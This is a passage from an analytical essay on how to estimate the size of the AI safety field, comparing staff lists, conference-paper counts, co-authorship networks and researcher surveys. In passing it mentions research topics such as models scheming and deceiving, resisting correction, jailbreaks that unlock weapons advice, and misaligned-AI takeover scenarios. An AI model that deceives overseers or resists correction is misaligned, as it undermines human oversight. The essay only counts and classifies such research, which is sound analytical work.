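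This leaves a lot to judgement. The Stanford Center for AI Safety has 20 posts, the most of any university entry on the technical list, but Leech used it as the example of "de facto" safety work in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. The centre may describe its work differently now, but on Leech's description it would have counted only if the test was the technical content of the work rather than its stated aim.

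The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, has 25 posts on the non-technical list. A staff member there told McAleese that these covered a very broad range of work in governance, ethics and the humanities, and that maybe a quarter was relevant to the governance of highly advanced AI. The staff member expected a similar problem with other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction for each organisation, might have guessed too high in some cases, and could lower the figure for Leverhulme.

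In 2022 McAleese first put the Leverhulme Centre at 10 people, with an upper bound of 70. A reader looked at the centre's page on the subject and found five people, one of whom McAleese had already counted at another Cambridge centre and another of whom didn't seem to work on safety. McAleese found 21 research fellows, many of whom also worked elsewhere. He reduced his figure to 5 and then to 4. The staff member's estimate, a quarter of the 25 posts on the new list, is about 6, which is much closer to the corrected 2022 figure than to the one McAleese published in 2025.

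A narrower rule would affect other entries too. Suppose that a funder wants to count only non-technical work aimed at existential risk. One possible recount removes four organisations in full and three quarters of Leverhulme:

| Organisation | FTE removed | Non-technical FTE left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McAleese's table | 0 | 489 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 15 | 474 |
| AI Now Institute | 15 | 459 |
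| Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI | 5 | 454 |
| Leverhulme Centre, three quarters | 19 | 435 |
| European AI Office | 50 | 385 |

These exclusions are only illustrative, and each can be disputed. The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how data and AI affect society, and much of its work concerns present harms. But a regulator that learns to inspect a hospital's AI system may be better prepared to inspect a dangerous one. Critch values fairness research for a similar reason. The AI Now Institute criticises the power of large technology companies. Anyone who worries that a small group could use AI to take lasting control has reason to count some of that work.

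Stanford's institute employs far more than five people, so McAleese's figure of 5 presumably counts only the staff he thought relevant. Removing those five would then deduct for irrelevant staff a second time. The reduction for Leverhulme relies on a rough guess by one employee, who is better placed to make it than an outsider.

The European AI Office affects the total most and is the hardest to exclude. It enforces the EU's rules on systemic risks from the most capable models, which may constrain AI companies more than most of the research on the list does. But it also promotes the use of AI in Europe and helps apply rules for ordinary products, work that a narrow count would leave out. Counting half of its 50 posts would give a total of 410.

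A similar recount changes the technical total less. Removing the Stanford Center for AI Safety and four small AI security companies (Realm Labs, Lakera, Virtue AI and Gray Swan AI, with 15 posts between them) reduces it by 6%, from 604 to 569, compared with a 21% fall in the full non-technical recount. A stricter recount that also removed Goodfire because it is a business would give 540. The rule probably affects the non-technical count more because many institutes study AI policy in general, whereas most groups on the technical list specialise in safety.

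### Mistakes in the rows

McAleese's original technical list included Apart Research twice by mistake, with 10 posts in one row and 40 in the other. A reader asked whether one figure was for the core team and the other included volunteers at Apart's hackathons, which are short research competitions. The corrected list has a single row with 30 posts.

The totals in the text don't always match the tables either:

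| Quantity | Original text | Original rows added up | Revised text | Revised rows added up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical organisations | 70 | 70 | 70 | 69 |
| Technical FTE, including closed organisations | 645 | 649 | 629 | 629 |
| Technical FTE, active only | 620 | 624 | 604 | 604 |
| Non-technical organisations | 45 | 45 | 49 | 45 |
| Non-technical FTE | 489 | 489 | 500 | 489 |

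The revised technical table still shows a total of 645. The revised text adds four non-technical organisations but only 11 posts, perhaps because those organisations are small or because McAleese lowered some older entries at the same time. The recount above uses the 489 posts listed row by row.

None of these slips changes the rounded total of 1,100. Errors in the staff estimates matter more, and they go in both directions. The CHAI researcher estimated his centre had 18 technical FTE, while McAleese's table lists 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had over 40 people, compared with 30 in the table.

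Several organisations appear on both lists. The British AI Security Institute has 50 technical and 25 non-technical posts, and Epoch AI has 5 technical and 20 non-technical. Dividing staff by the work they do is sensible, but the tables don't show who is in which group, so a reader can't rule out that some people were counted twice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is marked as closed on the technical list and has 5 advocacy posts on the non-technical list, which reflects its move from technical research to advocacy.

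A list lets people correct the row for their own employer without needing an opinion about the whole field. In 2022 a reader told McAleese that two organisations he had listed with 10 and 5 non-technical researchers had no full-time ones. He checked and deleted both. The reader could not have spotted these errors in a single total of 400.

Corrections would be easier if each row gave the number of staff, the assumed safety share, the source and the date. The Leverhulme row might then read "25 staff × 25% = 6", and someone who disagreed about the share could change only that figure. A column for support staff would also help, since Hilton's rules would exclude some people whom McAleese may have counted from team pages.

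### AI Watch as a source list

A count can also start from an existing database such as AI Watch, which Issa Rice began developing in October 2017. Hilton based his original figure of 300 on it, and used it for one of the three estimates behind his figure of 400. For that estimate, he took the number of staff and researchers listed at each organisation and judged how many worked directly on existential risk. He got 196 FTE in technical work and 151 in governance and strategy, or 347 altogether.

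AI Watch has no firm inclusion criteria. Rice generally looks for people who have published something new about AI safety, which can be an academic paper, a couple of blog posts or even a substantial comment on someone else's post. AI Watch includes office managers at safety organisations, although Rice was unsure about this. It excludes funders because Rice expected a separate website to cover them.

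If an organisation also does other work, Rice tries to add only the people who work on safety, but adds everyone when it isn't clear who those people are. This makes the database more complete but can greatly inflate the figure for a large company. On the home page, Rice describes a listing as mostly a "sociological indication" that someone is associated with the AI safety community, not a judgement that their work makes AI safer.

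The lists also contain former staff and advisers. The 64 people listed at the Future of Life Institute include Morgan Freeman, the actor, and Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018. Of the 9,061 positions in the database, 6,172 have no known end date, so users often can't tell whether someone has left. Paul Christiano appears at ten organisations, so adding up their totals would count him ten times. Misspellings also create duplicates, such as Jaan Tallinn and "Jan Tallinn" in the list for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

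Leech found 778 people in AI Watch in 2020. He warned that the list had many false positives, including inactive people and people who worked on existential risk in general, and that its last big update had been in 2018. He also found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew that 37 of them were full time. Some full-time researchers surely didn't post there, but the gap is so large that most of the 778 were probably not doing AI safety research as their main job.

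The database also left out people who clearly belonged in it. In 2022 a reader complained that it lacked several established researchers, including John Wentworth and Mark Xu, and apparently whole organisations such as Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center. Rice has since added both organisations, listing 21 people at Conjecture and 25, including Xu, at the Alignment Research Center. But Rice says individual researchers and interns are still often missing, because most names come from the websites of the main organisations.

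A count for 2026 would need a newer source. The home page lists its last update as June 2024, and the database has only 32 positions that started that year, compared with 534 for 2023. *AI Watch and Org Watch*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, records a change to the site's code or data in January 2026, but that could have been anything from new names to a small technical repair.

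AI Watch is more useful for finding names than for counting staff. The table compares its raw listings with McAleese's estimates for five organisations. McAleese's figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind combine technical and non-technical staff.

| Organisation | People listed on AI Watch | McAleese, 2022 | McAleese, 2025 (FTE) | Readers' comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 363 | 30 | 25 | no figure |
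| CSET | 170 | 10 | 20 | well under 10 in 2022 |
| CHAI | 122 | 25 | 10 | 18 technical FTE in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 91 | 30 | 40 | over 40 on the safety team in 2025 |
| Leverhulme Centre | 47 | 4 | 25 | about 6 of the 25 in 2025 |

Differences between McAleese's 2022 and 2025 figures are not reliable evidence that any one organisation grew or shrank. CHAI's figure fell by 15 and Leverhulme's rose by 21, but in both cases the 2025 estimate from someone who worked there is closer to McAleese's 2022 figure than to his 2025 one.

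## Counting papers and their authors

Searching published papers can find researchers whom a staff list misses. Counts of AI safety papers range from 383 to about 56,000, mainly because the people counting searched different publications and defined AI safety differently.

### How a paper count works

Counting papers starts with choosing where to look, such as the proceedings of the main machine learning conferences or a database of all academic articles. That usually gives tens of thousands of papers, too many to read, so the next step is to screen them automatically, using a list of keywords or a language model that reads each title and abstract. The screen applies a written definition of which papers belong to the field, and checking its results against human judgement or a second model shows how consistently it does so.

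Suppose a workshop paper describes a way to train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. A count of main conference programmes would leave it out. A search for "alignment" would miss it if the abstract mentions only refusals, and a definition limited to loss of control would exclude it even if the search found it.

The simplest check is the percentage of papers on which two judges agree, but this can be high by luck. If two people each accept 90% of papers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

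kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the judges agree no more often than they would by chance.

### Roytburg and Miller's keyword screen

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues. Four cover machine learning, five cover natural language processing (software that handles human language), and three specialise in AI ethics or trustworthy AI. Workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials were eligible if they appeared in the proceedings. The archives they used did not yet have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences.

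They wrote 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "interpretability", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "deepfakes". Nearly 12,000 papers matched at least one keyword. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to classify whether each paper's main contribution was in either field, which left 6,442 papers.

Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 75 known safety papers, 75 known ethics papers and 75 unrelated ones. The keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41% and 56%. The language model can remove wrong matches but can't recover papers the keywords missed. The known papers also came from the same surveys as the keywords, so the keywords probably miss a larger share of papers than the test showed.

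Two people then checked 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, and the model agreed with one of them on 109 and with the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but 111 divided by 120 is 0.925, so this appears to be the raw agreement rate, with no correction for chance.

The model chose which papers to keep, but Roytburg and Miller used the keywords again to sort them:

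safety score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched.

A paper with a score of 1 counts as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Incidental words can affect a paper's label. "Validation" is on the safety list, for example, so a study of gender bias that mentions validation in its abstract could be labeled mixed.

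### Silva and Oduro's definitions

Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years, including all of 2025. They included only main-programme papers, leaving out workshops, dataset and benchmark tracks, and the "Findings" papers that language conferences publish separately. They avoided keywords because a word like "alignment" can also have unrelated meanings, such as lining up two images.

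A DeepSeek language model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Safety meant work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, a definition close to the one in AI companies' safety policies.

Written rules covered the borderline cases. Robustness research counted as safety if it dealt with large language models, and as reliability if it dealt with ordinary image classifiers. Interpretability research counted as safety if it gave general insight into how models reason, even if the models were tiny. Research on explaining decisions to the people they affect, such as someone refused a loan, counted as ethics. So did research on social bias in language models, unless the paper mainly treated bias as a safety problem of the most advanced models.

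The first pass was deliberately lenient and kept 8,374 papers. In the second, another version of the model scored how central safety or ethics was to each paper, from 1 (a side note) through 2 (a goal equal to others) to 3 (the main goal). Silva and Oduro dropped the papers that scored 1, which left 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety. The model could also mark a paper's original class as wrong, but this didn't change the class.

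The number of safety papers grew from 34 (0.5% of those accepted) in 2020 to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 between 2020 and 2025, so there were only 69 more safety papers than ethics papers in 2025. The difference was much larger at the seven machine learning and language conferences, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

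Safety's overall lead over ethics depends on whether interpretability counts as safety research. Interpretability and closely related work made up 32.5% of safety papers in 2025, or about 417. Classifying these papers as reliability research would leave only 865 safety papers, well behind ethics. Safety research grew under either classification, since the same recount gives only 15 safety papers in 2020.

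Silva and Oduro checked the labels by rerunning both passes on samples of papers with Gemma, a Google model. The two models agreed on 98% of first-pass decisions about whether to keep a paper. In the second pass they agreed on 85% of decisions, but much of that agreement would have happened by chance, since 77% of papers passed this stage. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is this common, and another measure that handles this better gave 0.79.

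One of the two authors then labelled the papers on which the models disagreed. That author agreed with the original model on 29 of 34 disagreements from the second pass but only 12 of 30 from the first. In the other 18, the original model had kept a paper that the author would have dropped. Such errors are acceptable in a lenient first pass because the second pass can still remove those papers. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared are still in the totals.

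### Similar totals, different papers

Roytburg and Miller counted 6,442 papers and Silva and Oduro counted 6,408, but the two sets only partly overlap. By matching titles, Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own collection. Only about 61% of these were in Silva and Oduro's ethics or safety class after the first pass.

They agreed fairly well about ethics. Of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, 81% were also ethics under Silva and Oduro's definitions. Most of the disagreement was about the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety:

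| Silva and Oduro's class | Share of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers |
| --- | --- |
| Safety | 27.3% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% |
| General machine learning | 32.1% |

Including the reliability papers reflects a real difference in definition, because Roytburg and Miller followed an older and broader research agenda that covers robustness and all work on explaining AI decisions. Including the general machine learning papers is harder to defend. According to Silva and Oduro, these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. For example, "conservative" reinforcement learning keeps a system close to behaviour it has already seen.

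If Silva and Oduro are right about those papers, nearly a third of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers aren't about safety even on a fairly broad definition. Roytburg and Miller's check could have missed this because the people and the model applied the same instructions. Agreement was much higher at conferences that specialise in ethics, such as FAccT (97%), than at NeurIPS (37%), where papers on ordinary machine learning problems often share vocabulary with safety research.

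### From 6,408 papers to 28

Silva and Oduro also gave each paper a main topic. Someone who accepts all of their labels can still get four very different totals for AI safety:

| What counts as AI safety | Papers, 2020 to 2025 | Share of all 69,290 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics and safety as one field | 6,408 | 9.2% |
| Silva and Oduro's safety class | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| The safety class without interpretability | 1,421 | 2.1% |
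| Only control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |

The 28 papers consist of 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, 2 on control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and 1 on biological risk. That is surprisingly few for topics central to the public case for AI safety, but the count understates how much research on them exists.

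One reason is that each paper counts only once, under its main topic. A paper that uses interpretability to detect deception may be one of the 761 on interpretability, and a test of whether jailbreaks unlock weapons advice may be one of the 422 on red-teaming. The model could also record a secondary topic, but the count of 28 excludes secondary topics. The model also read only titles and abstracts, so it could not account for a section on deception that the abstract didn't mention.

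The choice of venues also affects the count. Tests for dangerous capabilities are often datasets or benchmarks, and Silva and Oduro excluded the conference tracks for these. They also excluded preprints and company reports, where much of this work first appears. One preprint they cite, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), is an example.

In their discussion, Silva and Oduro treat the 28 papers as all of the safety class's research on catastrophic risk. That seems too strict even by their own table, which lists another 113 papers on scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems that may be more capable than their supervisors). Still, if the true number of papers on the four topics were ten times as high, it would be only 280, or 13% of the safety class, so most conference research on safety is about other topics.

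### Governance changes sides

Roytburg and Miller list AI governance under ethics, both in their instructions to the language model and in their keywords. But their safety keywords include "existential risk" and "AI arms race", so a paper on governing existential risk would probably be mixed. Silva and Oduro have 183 papers on governance and law in their ethics class and 21 on policy and governance in their safety class.

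A researcher who writes about licences for large AI models could be counted as a safety worker in McAleese's tables, since staff counts like his usually treat such work as safety, but as an ethics author in Roytburg and Miller's. Anyone who adds academics from a paper count to a staff list therefore has to apply the same definition of safety to both.

Conference papers are a poor way to count governance researchers. Silva and Oduro's 204 papers cover six years, while McAleese counted 500 non-technical posts at one point in time. People in these posts often write reports, legislative briefings and law journal articles, which machine learning conferences don't publish.

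### Counts of the wider literature

ETO, the data project at CSET, looks beyond conferences by searching a database of hundreds of millions of academic articles. It defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real conditions with "minimal adverse side effects". The definition includes research on robustness, explanations, alignment and unwanted bias.

CSET staff labelled a sample of articles using this definition. ETO then wrote simple rules, such as keyword matches, and kept those that were correct for at least 74% of the articles they flagged. It used the rules to roughly label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on every English-language AI article in the database. The classifier sometimes includes irrelevant articles, so ETO describes its numbers as estimates.

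ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022. ETO later counted about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. For 2019 to 2024, ETO reports that 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, had an American author, which implies a total of roughly 56,000.

Figures for AI in medicine allow an estimate of safety's recent share of AI research. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles from 2019 to 2024 were about AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles in total, so 56,000 safety articles would be nearly 3%. Both percentages are too rough to show whether safety's share has grown.

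Silva and Oduro found a share of 3.1% for 2020 to 2025, although they defined safety much more narrowly than ETO did. The share is still that high because they compared safety papers only with other papers at leading conferences, while ETO's comparison includes everything from cancer detection to self-driving vehicles. A claim that safety is 2% or 6% of AI research is hard to interpret without knowing which papers were counted as AI research.

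ETO's definition is also narrower in some ways than its description as "very broad" suggests. It leaves out research agendas, and so probably ARCHES, Critch and Krueger's report on existential safety. It also excludes indirect effects, such as AI eventually destabilising governments. The three counts treat several common topics differently:

| Topic | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
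| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust image classifiers | safety | safety | reliability |
| Social bias in language models | safety | ethics | usually ethics |
| Privacy-preserving training | usually left out | ethics | ethics |
| Public policy on AI | usually left out | ethics | ethics or safety |

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, have the smallest total because they wanted to read the papers as well as count them. They searched two academic databases for articles containing an AI term, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage of an AI system's life, such as design or deployment. This gave 2,666 papers. They found another 117, some of them not peer reviewed, by following citations from 11 influential papers.

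The review included 383 papers. To qualify, a paper had to focus on AI, give safety as part of its motivation, and offer something useful beyond one narrow application. The review grouped the papers by risk, into eight kinds. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that resist correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

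Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is much broader than existential risk and grows out of ordinary safety engineering. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh adds that a narrow focus sidelines engineers who are already fixing today's unreliable systems. The review shows that there is a large literature on such problems. But its search terms included "robust", a standard word for methods that cope with noise and outliers, so it was always likely to find many papers on those methods.

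Their search also ended on 1 November 2023, just before the number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count more than tripled in a year. It left out online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge are central to AI safety discussion in some communities. Their 383 papers are a reasonable sample of one part of the literature up to 2023, but can't be used to estimate the size of the field or how many people in it care about existential risk.

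### From papers to people

Roytburg and Miller also counted authors and found 20,690 across their 6,442 papers. They labelled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers, so a safety researcher with even one ethics paper is labelled "mixed".

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with one paper | 8,401 | 6,261 | 1,464 | 16,126 |
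| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

The safety-only and mixed authors together number 13,426, about 22 times McAleese's 604 technical posts. Part of the difference comes from Roytburg and Miller's broad definition. If only 27.3% of the safety-only authors met Silva and Oduro's definition, the same share as in the comparison of papers, their number would fall from 9,634 to about 2,600. This estimate assumes that papers meeting the definition have about as many authors each as the rest.

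The table also includes everyone who published a relevant paper at these venues over six years, even students who have since left research, whereas a staff list covers only people who hold a post now. More than three quarters of the authors have only one paper in the set, and some of them presumably helped with a single experiment and went back to other work.

Among authors with at least two papers, 51% are mixed, meaning they have written about both safety and ethics. The number of safety authors is 1,233 without them and 3,561 with them. A compromise would be to weight each author by the share of their papers that concern safety, so that someone with three safety papers out of nine counts as a third of an author.

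Researchers do specialise in one field or the other, despite the 51% who are mixed. If authors chose their papers at random from Roytburg and Miller's collection, about 59% of those with two papers would be mixed, and about 96% of those with five. The real figure is lower than either. Some authors also count as mixed only because of the wording of an abstract, like the 1,464 whose single paper contains keywords from both lists.

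### How separate the two groups are

Roytburg and Miller's best-known result seems to contradict the large number of mixed authors. They linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of the links were between authors in the same group. They describe this as evidence of a deep divide between safety and ethics.

To see how both results can be true, it helps to work out which links the 83.1% includes. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links are with other safety authors and that 68.2% of ethics authors' links are with other ethics authors. All three percentages fit if, for every 100 links between the groups, there are 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

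- safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%
- overall: (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This leaves no room for mixed authors as a third group, so the calculation either omits their links or assigns each of them to one side. Omitting their links doesn't work with the strict labels in the table. A safety-only author and an ethics-only author can't have written one of the 6,442 papers together, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed, so there would be no links between the groups instead of 100.

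The network therefore probably uses looser labels, perhaps placing each mixed author on the side where most of their keywords fall. Roytburg and Miller say they worked with the filtered set of 6,442 papers, so they probably didn't add joint papers from outside it. Under looser labels, a professor with nine safety papers and one on fairness would count as mixed in the table but as a safety author in the network. If most of her co-authors also lean towards safety, she adds to both the 51% and the 83.1%.

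The 83.1% is still good evidence that people mostly work with others in their own field. If the same authors had formed the same number of links without regard to field, only about half would have been within one field. But a link shows only that two people wrote a paper together. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people who never write together may still read and use each other's work.

Their other measures suggest a weaker divide. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. But such a chain connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so ethics authors were slightly easier to reach from safety than from within their own field. When they allowed seven links, the gap between mixed pairs and same-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

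Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that the two fields depend on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels the figure was 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few prolific professors would connect almost any two groups of AI researchers.

*What holds AI safety together?*, a smaller study by social science doctoral students, looks at co-authorship within AI safety itself. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 and finds that universities are the most central institutions, while the leading AI companies are surprisingly insular. A small group of researchers with several affiliations connects the rest, and they often move between universities and companies in mid-career. An author list should count each of these researchers only once if they always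 publish under the same name.

### Why authors are not full-time posts

Authorship is a poor measure of how much time someone spent on a paper. A doctoral student may have worked on it for a year, her supervisor for an hour a week, and a colleague for the two days it took to run an experiment. Each counts as one author. Dividing credit for the paper equally among them would avoid giving large teams too much weight, but it wouldn't measure how much time each person spent.

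A rough conversion would start from the papers themselves:

full-time posts = papers per year × person-years per paper.

If each of Silva and Oduro's 1,282 safety papers from 2025 took half a person-year, they would represent 641 full-time posts. At one and a half person-years each, the total would be 1,923. Both person-year values are invented, and the real one surely varies a great deal between a short theoretical paper and a large experiment. The first result is close to McAleese's 604 technical posts only by coincidence. The calculation also leaves out rejected papers, failed projects and the time between doing the work and publishing it.

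Employers' publication habits differ too much for a single rate to convert papers into headcount. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* describes an attempt to classify AI companies' research by title alone. It cautions against directly comparing Google DeepMind's results, which came from an index of papers, with those for OpenAI and Anthropic, which came from posts on the companies' websites. It also suggests that DeepMind's safety share is a better guide to how its researchers divide their time.

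Academic databases can miss much of the safety work companies do. In ETO's list of the ten companies with the most AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, IBM has 241 and Robert Bosch, an engineering company that supplies carmakers, has 93. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, but Anthropic isn't on ETO's list, so it had at most 76 articles, the number for the company in tenth place.

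## Using surveys of researchers and reviews of research agendas

In a survey, researchers can say why they do their work and how much of their time it takes, while anyone sorting papers or staff pages has to guess both. But the best-known surveys of AI researchers have collected opinions about AI safety, not information on whether the respondents work on it.

### Asking AI researchers in general

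Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led a survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, her team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, including NeurIPS and ICML. They had working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 of those people (15%) answered at least one question.

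*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reproduces the definition of AI safety research that survey respondents read. The research had to be "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at making them more capable, and it had to reduce risk "beyond what is already accomplished for those goals by increasing AI system capabilities". This definition restricts the purpose of the research but not the kind or size of harm. Its examples range from research on existential risk to policy research on maximising the public benefits of AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably exclude the policy research because it isn't about harm.

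Grace's team also tested whether mentioning AI ethics changed respondents' answers. Some respondents saw an extra example, developing methods to find and reduce bias in AI models. The team asked everyone how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, and with 1,329 respondents a true difference above about 0.14 is unlikely. Overall, 70% wanted society to prioritise the research more or much more.

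Despite that result, the example could still change a headcount. A respondent who wants more research on both bias and extinction may give the same answer about priorities whichever example she reads. But a fairness researcher asked whether she works on AI safety might say yes only if she read the bias example.

Grace's team ran the survey again in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. This time 72% wanted more safety research. Because the leading AI companies publish less and less at the six venues, the team thought those companies' researchers were probably underrepresented, which would be a serious gap in a count of safety workers.

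In the same survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio also describes a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Both results could be right, but neither shows how many people work full-time on AI safety.

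*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a survey that came closer to a headcount. Machine learning researchers rated their familiarity with AI safety from 0, for people hearing of it for the first time, to 4, "very familiar (worked on the topic)". The top rating combines knowledge with work, so someone who wrote one safety paper years ago could choose it. The scale also has no suitable answer for someone who had read widely about AI safety but never worked on it.

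In that survey, 68% of respondents wanted more priority for AI safety, compared with 47% in Grace's 2016 survey, though the researchers warned that different definitions might explain the rise. Grace's 2023 result suggests that opinion did change. Her team got 70% with the same definition as in earlier years, apart from the bias example that some respondents saw. But they had also expanded the survey from two venues to six, so they surveyed a slightly different population.

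### Who answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that Grace's 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm, for example because people who worry about AI might be more willing to answer questions about it.

Grace responds to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but thinks there are too few of them to change the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats this figure as a rough upper limit on the safety community's share. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment,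 the same as everyone else.

This is a good defence of the median. It wouldn't protect a headcount, because a small group that answers too often barely moves a median but directly inflates an estimate of its own size. If the group makes up a share *p* of respondents and its members are *r* times as likely to answer as other people, then

true share = *p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)).

Applied to the 10.3% with a particular interest, the formula gives very different totals for plausible values of *r*:

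| Likelihood of answering, compared with other authors | True share of authors | Number among the 18,459 authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the same | 10.3% | 1,901 |
| twice as high | 5.4% | 1,002 |
| three times as high | 3.7% | 680 |

Even the lowest figure measures interest rather than the number of safety workers. It also leaves out people who never publish at the six venues, including many governance researchers.

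Chance adds further uncertainty when the group is small. Suppose 1% of the authors, or about 185 people, work mainly on existential risk. With 2,778 random responses, a typical 95% interval for their number would run from about 116 to 253. Grace's team asks only a fraction of respondents many of the questions, so that the survey can include more. If only a quarter of respondents saw the question, the interval would widen to between 48 and 321.

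Some differences in response rates are easier to correct. In 2023, women were about 66% as likely to answer as the average person contacted, and people who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely. Someone making a count could give both groups' answers more weight.

### Surveys within the community

Many interviewers start with people already known as AI safety experts. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 such experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose them partly at random, but favoured senior people, a variety of backgrounds and opinions, and people who were easy to track down. Nobody from MIRI was available, although MIRI had been influential in the field and several participants criticised it.

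The interviewer asked participants about human-level AI, existential catastrophe and what the AI safety community should do about them, but didn't give them a definition of AI safety to accept or reject. Everyone the interviewer approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the sample could not include a fairness researcher with no interest in that risk. Participants could bring up present harms, and some emphasised extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions, but only as ways an existential disaster might happen.

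Even so, the participants disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. The interviews didn't all cover the same topics, so the other eight didn't necessarily hold a view in between. The interviews help show what people in the community think, but they can't show how large the community is or who belongs to it.

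For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. If someone used concern about automating AI research to decide who counts as working on AI safety, the headcount would depend partly on how many company staff they interviewed.

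A count can be too broad and too narrow at once. According to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the effective altruism movement had about 2,000 highly engaged members in 2021, of whom 450 were working on AI safety. That is more than the 363 full-time researchers in McAleese's own tables for the entire field in 2022. His tables surely missed some people, but the more likely explanation is that many of the 450 were students, support staff or part-time contributors. The 450 also excludes everyone outside the movement who does safety research.

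In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech estimated the size of the dedicated community by starting with everyone in effective altruism. He then narrowed that number by interest in AI risk, by whether people did direct work, and by the share of their time it took, noting that the field had many hobbyists. An 80,000 Hours discussion group on AI safety had 400 members at the time, but almost all of them were junior. Joining a discussion group takes little effort, so its membership mostly shows how many people would like to be involved.

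### Reviews of research agendas

A research agenda is a line of work with a shared goal and method, such as using weak models to supervise stronger ones. Reviewers of research agendas usually define the field by example. They choose which agendas to include, then name the people working on them.

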